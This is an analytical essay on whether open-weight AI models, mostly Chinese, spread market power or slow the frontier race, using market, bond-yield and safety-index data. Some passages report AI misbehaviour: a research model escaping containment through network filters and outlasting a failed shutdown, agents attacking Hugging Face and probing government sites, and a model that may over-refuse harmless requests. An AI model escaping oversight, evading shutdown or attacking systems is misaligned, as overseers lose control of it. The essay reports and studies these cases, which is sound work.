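In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a model deemed too dangerous for general release. Five months after Mythos Preview, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well. The committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But five months is hardly different from six, and Epoch's October estimate of the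 lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was slightly longer.

The public gap, between open models and the best closed models on sale, is the right measure for the argument that openness spreads power, because customers choose among models they can buy. For the race, the private gap between open models and the best models companies have built, released or not, matters more because companies use their best models to develop the next ones. An unreleased model is also harder to copy, since rivals cannot query it and train on its answers.

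### A third of the work for 4 per cent of the money

Mozilla wrote in the announcement of its report that open models do roughly a third of real-world AI work but earn only 4 per cent of the revenue. Both numbers seem to come from much narrower data. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2026), the one-third figure is a share of the tokens, or small pieces of text, that pass through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models through one interface.

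The 4 per cent revenue share matches a finding in Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), which also used OpenRouter data. MIT Sloan reports that closed models accounted for close to 80 per cent of tokens and nearly 96 per cent of revenue between May and September 2025. The Open Source Initiative, citing Mozilla, reports the 4 per cent alongside a fifth of usage instead of a third. Mozilla's announcement therefore probably combines a 2026 usage figure with a 2025 revenue figure.

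The contrast still holds, because Vercel, a company that hosts websites and AI applications, recorded almost the same pair of figures in a single month. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that in June 2026 open-weight models handled 29 per cent of Vercel's tokens for less than 4 per cent of the spending. Anthropic's models handled 32 per cent of the tokens for 61 per cent of the spending, so its customers paid about fourteen times as much per token as users of open-weight models.

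Nagle and Yue's shares imply that tokens from closed models cost about six times as much as tokens from open ones, which agrees with the average in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. Many customers still chose closed models, even on a service designed to make switching easy.

OpenRouter carries just under 1 per cent of the market, and its customers are probably more willing than most to try open models. Token counts also exaggerate how many people use open models, because these models handle much of the work of coding assistants and autonomous agents, which can use a great many tokens on one task (Business Standard, 2026). When requests are counted instead, Google's models received 28.7 per cent in July, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's together received about 20 per cent. Open models have gained ground by this measure too, with DeepSeek overtaking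 Google on 3 August after Google had led for 51 weeks.

Another common figure is that three providers serve about 88 per cent of companies' API use. It comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In its mid-year report, Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that spending on model APIs had more than doubled in about six months, from $3.5 billion. Its follow-up at the end of 2025 estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of companies' spending, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent, for a total of 88 per cent. The figure is now a year old and measures spending more than the amount of work done with the models. It also leaves out companies that download a model and run it themselves, which are the clearest examples of the independence that supporters of openness want.

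Open models may have spread power even if they earn only a small share of revenue, because customers who pay less are better off. The small share matters for the next generation of models, because closed companies can spend their income on research and hardware, whereas the developer of an open model may receive nothing when another company hosts it or a customer downloads it.

### What American companies do with Chinese models

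The House report describes three such customers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and like Airbnb it has paid Chinese developers nothing.

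DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of these models almost immediately, but one is part of a larger system and would take about six months to replace. How hard a model is to replace therefore depends on what the company has built around it.

The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot and sold the result under its own name. Anysphere gained a product without training a model from scratch, but its customers learned of Moonshot's role only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, they could not take that supplier into account.

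The committees investigated companies known to use Chinese models, so these cases show how deeply a business can rely on them but not how many businesses do. The report says that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. The two Republican committee chairmen who wrote it also want the federal government to restrict such models. The companies' own accounts are more informative than the report's comparison with Huawei, whose telephone equipment American networks had to remove at great expense. DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models with far less effort.

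### What stays scarce when the weights are free

In their 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*, David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker accepted that the most open AI systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend them. But they argued that only organisations with large resources, nearly always companies, can build such systems from scratch or run them at scale. They concluded that openness alone would not bring democratic access or real competition.

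They also made the stronger claim that openness can entrench large companies. A company that gives away a popular tool can set the standard for everyone else's work and benefit from volunteers' improvements. Their examples included Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, both free software for building AI. They added that companies used the language of openness to argue against regulation.

Their first claim holds up well for chips and data centres. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Chinese data centres are also much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (*Huawei Horinger*), compared with 1,475,000 for SpaceX's site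 in Tennessee (*Colossus 2*).

Horinger therefore has about 5.5 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) had put it at roughly 7 per cent earlier in November. Epoch projects that Horinger will have capacity equal to 141,000 H100s in early 2028, which would still be less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. These estimates rely partly on satellite images and compare two sites rather than two countries, though Horinger is one of the largest sites in China.

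Some developers of open models have to rent computing power from companies that also compete with them. Reflection, an American start-up that wants to build open frontier models, uses Colossus 2, a data centre that belongs to SpaceX's AI business, which makes its own models. Anthropic and Cursor use it too. Cursor is less dependent on closed models because it can build on Moonshot's open models, but it still needs another company's data centre.

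Moonshot depends on Nvidia chips that it doesn't own. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company dropped a plan to use a data centre in Indonesia after the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases. It expects to need at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model still arrived 64 days behind and no other open developer filled the gap, the average lag would rise from about five months to eight.

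Moonshot may also rent Nvidia chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of a deal for 32 servers containing chips that the United States bans from sale there. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips, so it is much weaker evidence of Moonshot's dependence than the Indonesian plan.

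Training data is also hard to get. Open releases seldom fully describe the data they used, and open developers rely on others for data. The House report says American firms help supply training data to Chinese laboratories. It also cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. If much of these developers' progress depends on those answers, closed companies could widen the gap by policing their accounts better.

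Closed companies have an advantage in distribution because they sell a finished service. In Mozilla's survey, 79 per cent of developers used open models, but only 51 per cent had put them into products, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Developers' most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure, at 27 per cent, while 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. Closed services also come with the security certificates and privacy terms that hospitals and other large customers need. Even OpenRouter, a service that helps customers switch between models, will belong to a large company, since the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it in August 2026.

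The claim that openness entrenches large companies holds up less well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google earn most of the money, mainly from closed models, so openness did not put them in that position. Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot became major suppliers by publishing their weights, although Widder, West and Whittaker were mainly worried about large American companies. Giving models away does help companies that sell chips and rent out computers, because users such as DoorDash still have to pay to run a free model.

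Scarce hardware also limits followers less than leaders, because a company can come close to an existing model with far less computation than the first developer used. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the computation. Better methods and copied answers could both explain the difference.

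### Whose power has grown

Businesses that can run their own models have gained the most independence. Airbnb can change its version of Qwen without asking Alibaba, and nobody can switch that version off from abroad. Companies without engineers or suitable hardware benefit less directly, although they can hire one of several firms to run an open model for them.

Criminals have gained too. The House report cites public accounts of an attacker who used an open-source tool with a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for only about $1,000 each. An open model six months behind the best models can still be used to do a lot of damage, because many victims' defenses are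 more than six months out of date.

Chinese developers have gained influence without much income. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at more than 700 million. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, since one company may download the same model many times. But eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, a great many companies now publish weights, but users adopt only a few of the models.

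Some influential developers of open models are large companies, such as Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. The House report says that state funds and subsidised computing help China's leading developers to sustain heavy losses. It also quotes China's State Council as wanting an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". American companies that adopt these models to avoid relying on Anthropic or OpenAI may come to rely on developers that answer to the Chinese government, though this doesn't mean the state directs every release.

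The new dependency is weaker than the old one, because an open developer can only withhold its next model or attach stricter terms to it. Kimi K3's licence already sets extra terms for larger businesses that sell access to the model. Alibaba keeps some models closed, including Qwen3-Max, and according to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

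If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, American businesses could turn to Amazon's Ergo. Closed models reached Ergo's score of 323 on Raschka's index 84 days before they reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, so losing access to future Chinese models would set these businesses back by about three months at first. The House report said on 20 November that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance, and Amazon released Ergo eleven days later. Ergo's score doesn't show whether it can match Chinese models on price. Relying on Ergo would also make businesses dependent on Amazon, one of the large technology companies that open-source AI is supposed to counterbalance.

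## Have open releases slowed the leading companies?

Open models give customers more independence, but whether they slow the race depends on how the leading companies respond. If the prize effect is strong, a good open release makes being first worth less, so those companies are likely to spend less on their next models or test them for longer. If the effect is weak, or new competitors outweigh it, the companies are likely to launch sooner, cut prices or loosen their safety commitments.

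We can't tell which of these predictions is right from price cuts alone. Lower prices would also follow from the prize argument, because an open rival shrinks the leader's income partly by forcing prices down. We also need to know whether the leader then becomes more careful.

### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

The best-known test came on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek offered it free in an app and charged developers about one twenty-seventh of the price of OpenAI's o1.

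Investors at first reacted as if the leading companies would spend less. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites a report that attributed a sell-off of Nvidia shares on 27 January to R1. Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in value as investors questioned how much AI companies needed to spend. But the companies kept spending, and by July Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, well above its value before the fall.

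Altman also responded on 27 January, writing on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. This is direct evidence that an open release can make a leading company want to hurry, but OpenAI and others had already planned much of what followed.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Likely link to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres | None, as it came one day after R1 |
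| 24 January | Meta set its capital spending for the year at $60–65 billion | Weak, as such budgets take longer than four days |
| 31 January | OpenAI released o3-mini at 63 per cent below the price of o1-mini, and gave free users access | Weak for the timing, as OpenAI had announced the model in December; possible for the terms |
| February | OpenAI began to show users more of its models' reasoning | Strong, as Altman credited R1 |
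| April | The US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Partial, as it had been tightening such controls since 2022 |
| April | Meta raised its spending plan to $64–72 billion | Unclear, as Meta also cited dearer hardware |
| August | OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019 | Strong, though other open models mattered too |

Amodei gave a reason for the continued spending in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that companies spend more on training as it gets cheaper, because a more intelligent model is worth so much. In his view, a company that learns to train today's model for half the money will put the savings into a better one. If he is right, efficient open methods speed up the leaders, who have the most chips to use them on.

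There is also some evidence that safety testing has become more rushed. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers days instead of the months they once had, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient. But the newspaper named Google and xAI among the rivals as well as Meta, so the report is weak evidence about the effect of open models in particular.

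The US government treated R1 as a reason to go faster. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. In March, OpenAI told the White House that R1 showed America's lead was narrowing, and used this to argue for relief from state AI laws. The administration's AI plan, *Winning the Race*, published in July, encouraged American companies to release open models. It therefore promoted openness as a way to compete with China rather than as a way to calm the competition.

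OpenAI released its own open model, gpt-oss, on 5 August. Soon after R1 came out, Altman had said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that changing this was not its highest priority. He announced an open-weight model in March. Competition led OpenAI to make the model, but in July Altman postponed it for more safety tests because nobody could take the weights back after release. The model was about as good as one OpenAI had been selling since April, and two days later the company launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model, so it could compete with open developers without giving up its lead.

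None of these companies appears to have slowed down because of R1. But investment might have grown even faster without it, and one release is a small sample.

### Bond yields after open and closed releases

Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, compared 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. The study tracks bond yields, the annual return investors receive for lending. In theory, long-term yields should rise if people expect AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone, since saving for the future matters less in either case. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields fell around the releases of leading models, nearly all of them closed.

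Björkegren tracked yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Many of these periods overlap, so the study uses a regression that estimates an effect for each day of the period, for open and closed releases, after allowing for the general trend. The total change is the sum of the daily effects.

Yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 13–18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11–15 around open ones. When both kinds of release were pooled, the effect was close to zero. Neither a model's quality nor its distance from the frontier explained the difference, and Chinese open models had a similar effect to other open models. The fall after closed releases is better supported, because in several checks Björkegren could not clearly distinguish the rise after open ones from the trend.

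One possible explanation is that open models let many more businesses invest in AI, so they borrow more and push yields up. That would count against the idea that openness reduces investment, but only for the economy as a whole. The extra borrowers might be hospitals and banks that adapt free models, while the frontier companies respond differently. Bond yields also don't measure how long anyone tests a model.

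Share prices are a closer measure of the size of the prize. In 2023 and 2024, shares in several large American technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones, as the prize argument would predict. But the estimates are imprecise, and when later releases are included, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in those years, so the comparison excludes them.

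The study also has to assume that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds. R1 came out on the day of Trump's inauguration, and new tariffs followed within two weeks. Björkegren found that the pattern did not depend on any particular release, which eases this concern. But if racing companies time their launches to answer one another, a closed release will often closely follow an open one, and the regression can separate their effects only by assuming that they add up.

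### Clauses about careless rivals

Some companies' safety rules allow for changes in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and asked for Tegmark's view.

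The conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but they tie OpenAI's standards to those of the least careful of its capable rivals. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 per cent of attempted misuse and a rival's stop 20 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 30 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would limit this, and that condition is weak if criminals can already use the rival's model.

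The clause applies to both closed and open rivals, but an open-weight model is more likely to trigger it because users can remove the model's safeguards. An open release could in this way make a closed company less careful without shortening its lead.

R1 can't be the origin of such clauses, because Anthropic had one in October 2024, three months before R1's release. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, and promised in that case to press the US government for regulation. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month included a test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which a model can pass more easily once someone else has released an equivalent.

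In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. Kaplan told *Time* that commitments by one company made little sense while its competitors were pressing ahead. His explanation fits the Moloch account well, but he was speaking of competitors in general, not developers of open models in particular.

OpenAI's wording seems to have survived at least until September 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on the company's duties under European law, says that OpenAI will keep using the Preparedness Framework alongside it. In August the company announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still assessed a new model under that framework and linked to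 the April 2025 revision. The model, Astra, was the first that OpenAI placed at the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Capable open models with removable safeguards were easy to find by then, so OpenAI could have argued for weaker requirements, but it added safeguards for Astra instead.

### Faster progress and cheaper models

AI development as a whole has sped up while open models have spread. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025.

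Prices have fallen quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, a score of 75 per cent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, compared with the 47-fold drop that the average rate would give over 18 months.

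These figures rule out that open models have made frontier progress very slow, but we can't tell from them how fast it would have been without open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be racing one another anyway, and companies increasingly use AI to build new models. Open releases could have slowed the leaders a little while competition and AI-assisted development sped them up a great deal, or open releases could have sped them up too. The pretraining loss figures also come from a single company's models and don't measure how much care went into them.

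Price cuts are also hard to attribute to open models. A closed company may cut its prices because an open model threatens it, because another closed company does, or because it has found a cheaper way to run its models. Lower prices also don't necessarily reduce the revenue that companies are competing for. If the price falls to a tenth and customers use twenty times as much, the seller's revenue doubles. Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing suggests that it expects this revenue to grow.

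A better test would compare different kinds of work. Open models lag closed ones far less at building websites than at finding facts in very long texts. If the prize effect were strong, closed companies should be putting less effort, relative to customer demand, into building websites than into finding facts in long texts. Companies don't publish the figures needed to check this.

### Could OpenAI afford to pause?

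OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026. It first halted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes this pause to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and to early tests suggesting that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared.

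The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided to abandon the escaped model and start a new run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

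These pauses are a problem for a strict version of the Moloch argument, in which no company can ever stop alone. OpenAI did stop, and in August its main rival, Anthropic, did not join it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

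But the pauses totaled about 25 days, and neither stopped the business. Fortune (2026) reported that customer products and other research continued during the first. Astra was on sale by early September, and demand was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company already turning customers away loses few sales by delaying its next model. By mid-November OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic at the top of Epoch AI's index, so it had not lost its position either.

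Continuing could also have harmed OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Lawmakers were also pressing the laboratories. OpenAI may have stopped partly because another incident would have hurt it more than losing a few weeks. Liability is meant to strengthen selfish reasons for care like this one.

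The continuing burden of monitoring and security is better evidence of restraint than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also says that tighter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In October OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline training environments that the company tests by having its strongest models try to break out. A rival that skips these measures can move faster every month, rather than only during a two-week pause.

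Anthropic has since tried a longer delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6–12 months in most cases. Six weeks would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead, and nearly half of the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the closed frontier. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

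Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since the essay contained other announcements and the shares had been volatile, but it does count against the assumption that shareholders will always force a company to hurry.

The same essay gives a rough measure of how much rivalry still constrains Anthropic. The company will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, but Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he wants the law to require. Competition is the obvious reason for the gap, though some of it may have other causes, such as the difficulty of changing how researchers work.

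OpenAI has asked for common rules too. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). Altman said that the shift towards safety would have a downside but would be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). By the end of November the company was arguing that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind, and that its own pause had hurt its competitive position (summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Trump had already rejected the idea of "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

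The companies hardly mentioned open models when explaining why they paused. OpenAI cited its own incidents and Astra's capabilities, and Amodei mentioned Chinese models, most of which are open, as a limit on how long Anthropic could wait. If the prize effect had been at work, one would expect a company to say there was little point in rushing because rivals would soon match its model. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman credit competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, but they also say it drives progress. The pauses therefore show that a closed leader can stop for a few weeks when its own systems alarm it, though no leader has yet stopped for longer than its lead.

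## Does competitive pressure persist among open developers?

The leading open-weight developers spent 2026 overtaking each other, often within a month or two, even though they give their models away. If companies race mainly to own something nobody else has, these developers should have less reason to race one another.

### A year of overtaking

Most of the contest was between Chinese companies. In February, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5 and Alibaba released Qwen3.5. DeepSeek released V4 in the spring. Lambert dates GLM-5.2 to June, Moonshot's Kimi K3 to July and GLM-5.3 to August. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Leads were short. In June, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, but NIST, the US standards institute, found that Kimi K3 outperformed it.

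No company can train a leading model from scratch in a month, so Zhipu can hardly have built GLM-5.3 in response to Kimi K3. A company can quickly move a launch date, change a licence or retrain the model it has. Maier (2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The sequence of releases is therefore better evidence that several companies are nearly level than that each release provokes the next.

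These developers compete for users, who may later pay for hosting or support. Some users are also rivals. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

Licences show which income the developers want to protect. Kimi K3's $20 million threshold applies to businesses that sell access to the model and so compete with Moonshot's own service. Companies that use the model internally are exempt, according to TechInformed. Lambert lists similar $20 million thresholds in the licences of MiniMax's M3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence in June, but two months later its licence for GLM-5.3 required a security review for companies above a $10 billion threshold. By contrast, Google dropped its custom terms for Gemma 4.

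Open developers also benefit from a strong reputation, including with governments. Two days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) celebrated the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. This was publicity, not funding, but companies that earn little from their models need investors or state support, and a reputation for having the best open model probably helps them get it.

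Open developers also keep a brief period of exclusivity. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for about 12 days before it published the weights. In Gan's model, openness ends the race only if laboratories publish their findings immediately, but these companies wait until a model is finished, so they can still compete for a head start. Publication does make the next lead harder to build, because Moonshot also released parts of its computing infrastructure with Kimi K3, according to The Decoder.

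### Why companies open some models and close others

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) treat openness as a trade-off. A developer that opens its model gives up fees but saves on hosting, gains reputation and lets specialist companies improve the model.

In their formula, the improvement a specialist makes doesn't depend on how good the model was to begin with. Suppose the model is half open, its developer would take half the revenue if it were closed, and running it costs a tenth of the revenue. The specialist then raises its performance by 0.175. That nearly doubles the performance of a model that starts at 0.2 but adds less than 9 per cent to one that starts at 2. A developer with a strong model has less to gain from outside help and more fees to lose, so it tends to keep the model closed.

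Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, ask how open a developer should be when it expects a rival. Their model has two periods and works as follows:

1. An established developer sets a high or low fee and decides how open to make its model.
2. A customer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, adapts the model. Openness makes this cheaper, so the customer does more of it.
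3. The customer gains experience that makes the same developer's next model cheaper to adapt.
4. A rival offers its own model at the low fee. Whatever the first developer published makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt too, because the customer can reuse tools and tests.
5. The customer picks whichever model is more profitable.

Openness therefore helps the first developer win customers early but helps its rival later. The customer stays with the first developer if kQ ≥ η, where Q is the adaptation work the customer did in the first period, k is how much that experience lowers later costs, and η is the first developer's openness. The table shows the developer's best choice for the values used in one of the paper's charts.

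| Value of the customer's experience (k) | Best fee at first | Openness, as a share of the maximum | Whose model the customer uses next | Developer's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | High | 100% | The rival's | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | High | 22% | The developer's | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Low | 86% | The developer's | 9.0 |

When experience is worth little, keeping the customer costs too much, so the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the customer leave. When experience is worth more, the developer withholds information that would help the rival. When experience is worth even more, the developer charges a low fee so that the customer works with the model enough to stay, even though the model is fairly open.

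A law that required full openness could backfire in the last case. The developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would switch to the high fee. The customer would do 39 per cent less adaptation work at first, and 9 per cent more later with the rival's model. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss outweighs the later gain. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience to another model.

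Xu and colleagues assume that the competing AI models are equally good, and they leave out research. Their analysis can therefore show why companies might change how open they are, but not whether they rush or skip tests. It also covers only two periods, and both developers open fully in the second because no further rival is coming. Real developers always expect another rival, so they always have a reason to hold something back.

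### Alibaba and Meta as tests

Alibaba is the paper's main example. It gives away Qwen weights and charges customers who want Alibaba to run the models for them. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen, which suggests that openness did bring early adoption.

Alibaba releases the weights of some models and keeps its strongest ones closed, rather than simply becoming more or less open over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Qwen 3.5 Max as closed, although Alibaba had published weights for other models in the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, and Bloomberg reported its claim that the model rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's. This pattern better fits the account of Qiu and colleagues, who expect developers to close their best models and open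 weaker ones.

Their account fits Moonshot and Zhipu less well, because both published the weights of their best models. These companies may expect less income from a closed model, since neither has a cloud business of Alibaba's size to sell it through. They may also value reputation more, as newcomers often do.

Meta changed course twice. It made Llama weights widely available through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark only through its own applications and a paid interface. By October it also had Muse Spark Open, whose licence sets conditions for companies that sell access. Xu and colleagues' model could explain each step by a change in the value of keeping customers, but customers' experience can hardly have changed so much in about six months. Meta was also struggling to keep up with its rivals, and Xu and colleagues warn that differences in capability or marketing can produce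 the same patterns as their model.

### How open and closed developers score on safety

If open developers faced less competitive pressure, they might take more care. The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, then averaged them within each area, then across areas.

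| Company | Weights of its best model | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 2.01 |
| Meta | Closed | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Open | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Closed | 0.87 |
| xAI | Closed | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Open | 0.33 |

The three companies with open frontier weights scored 0.56 on average, and the six others scored 1.63. Most of this gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other three closed developers averaged 0.95, and Zhipu scored about the same as Alibaba and higher than xAI. The leading three are also richer and publish far more about their safety work.

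Disclosure strongly affects a company's score because the index relies mainly on public information and can't easily distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. Zhipu was the only open developer among the five companies that answered the institute's survey. One of the 37 indicators also lowers the scores of companies that release weights without tamper-resistant safeguards, so a small part of the gap follows from how the index defines safety.

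Tests of the models themselves show a smaller divide. On a Stanford benchmark of whether models refuse improper requests, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 0.94, the highest of the eight models tested and just above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.93. Mistral's model scored 0.40. GLM 5.1 did much worse on a test of balancing harmlessness with helpfulness, so it may refuse many harmless requests too.

A better comparison would follow one company as it changed its policy. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, and during that period it kept the weights of its newest model private. But reviewers credited its additional testing and fuller safety framework, and Meta could have made both changes while publishing its weights.

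Competition seems to affect the two groups differently. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors do. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral have published no safety framework, so they had no pledge to weaken. Moonshot isn't in the index.

### What Moonshot gave up

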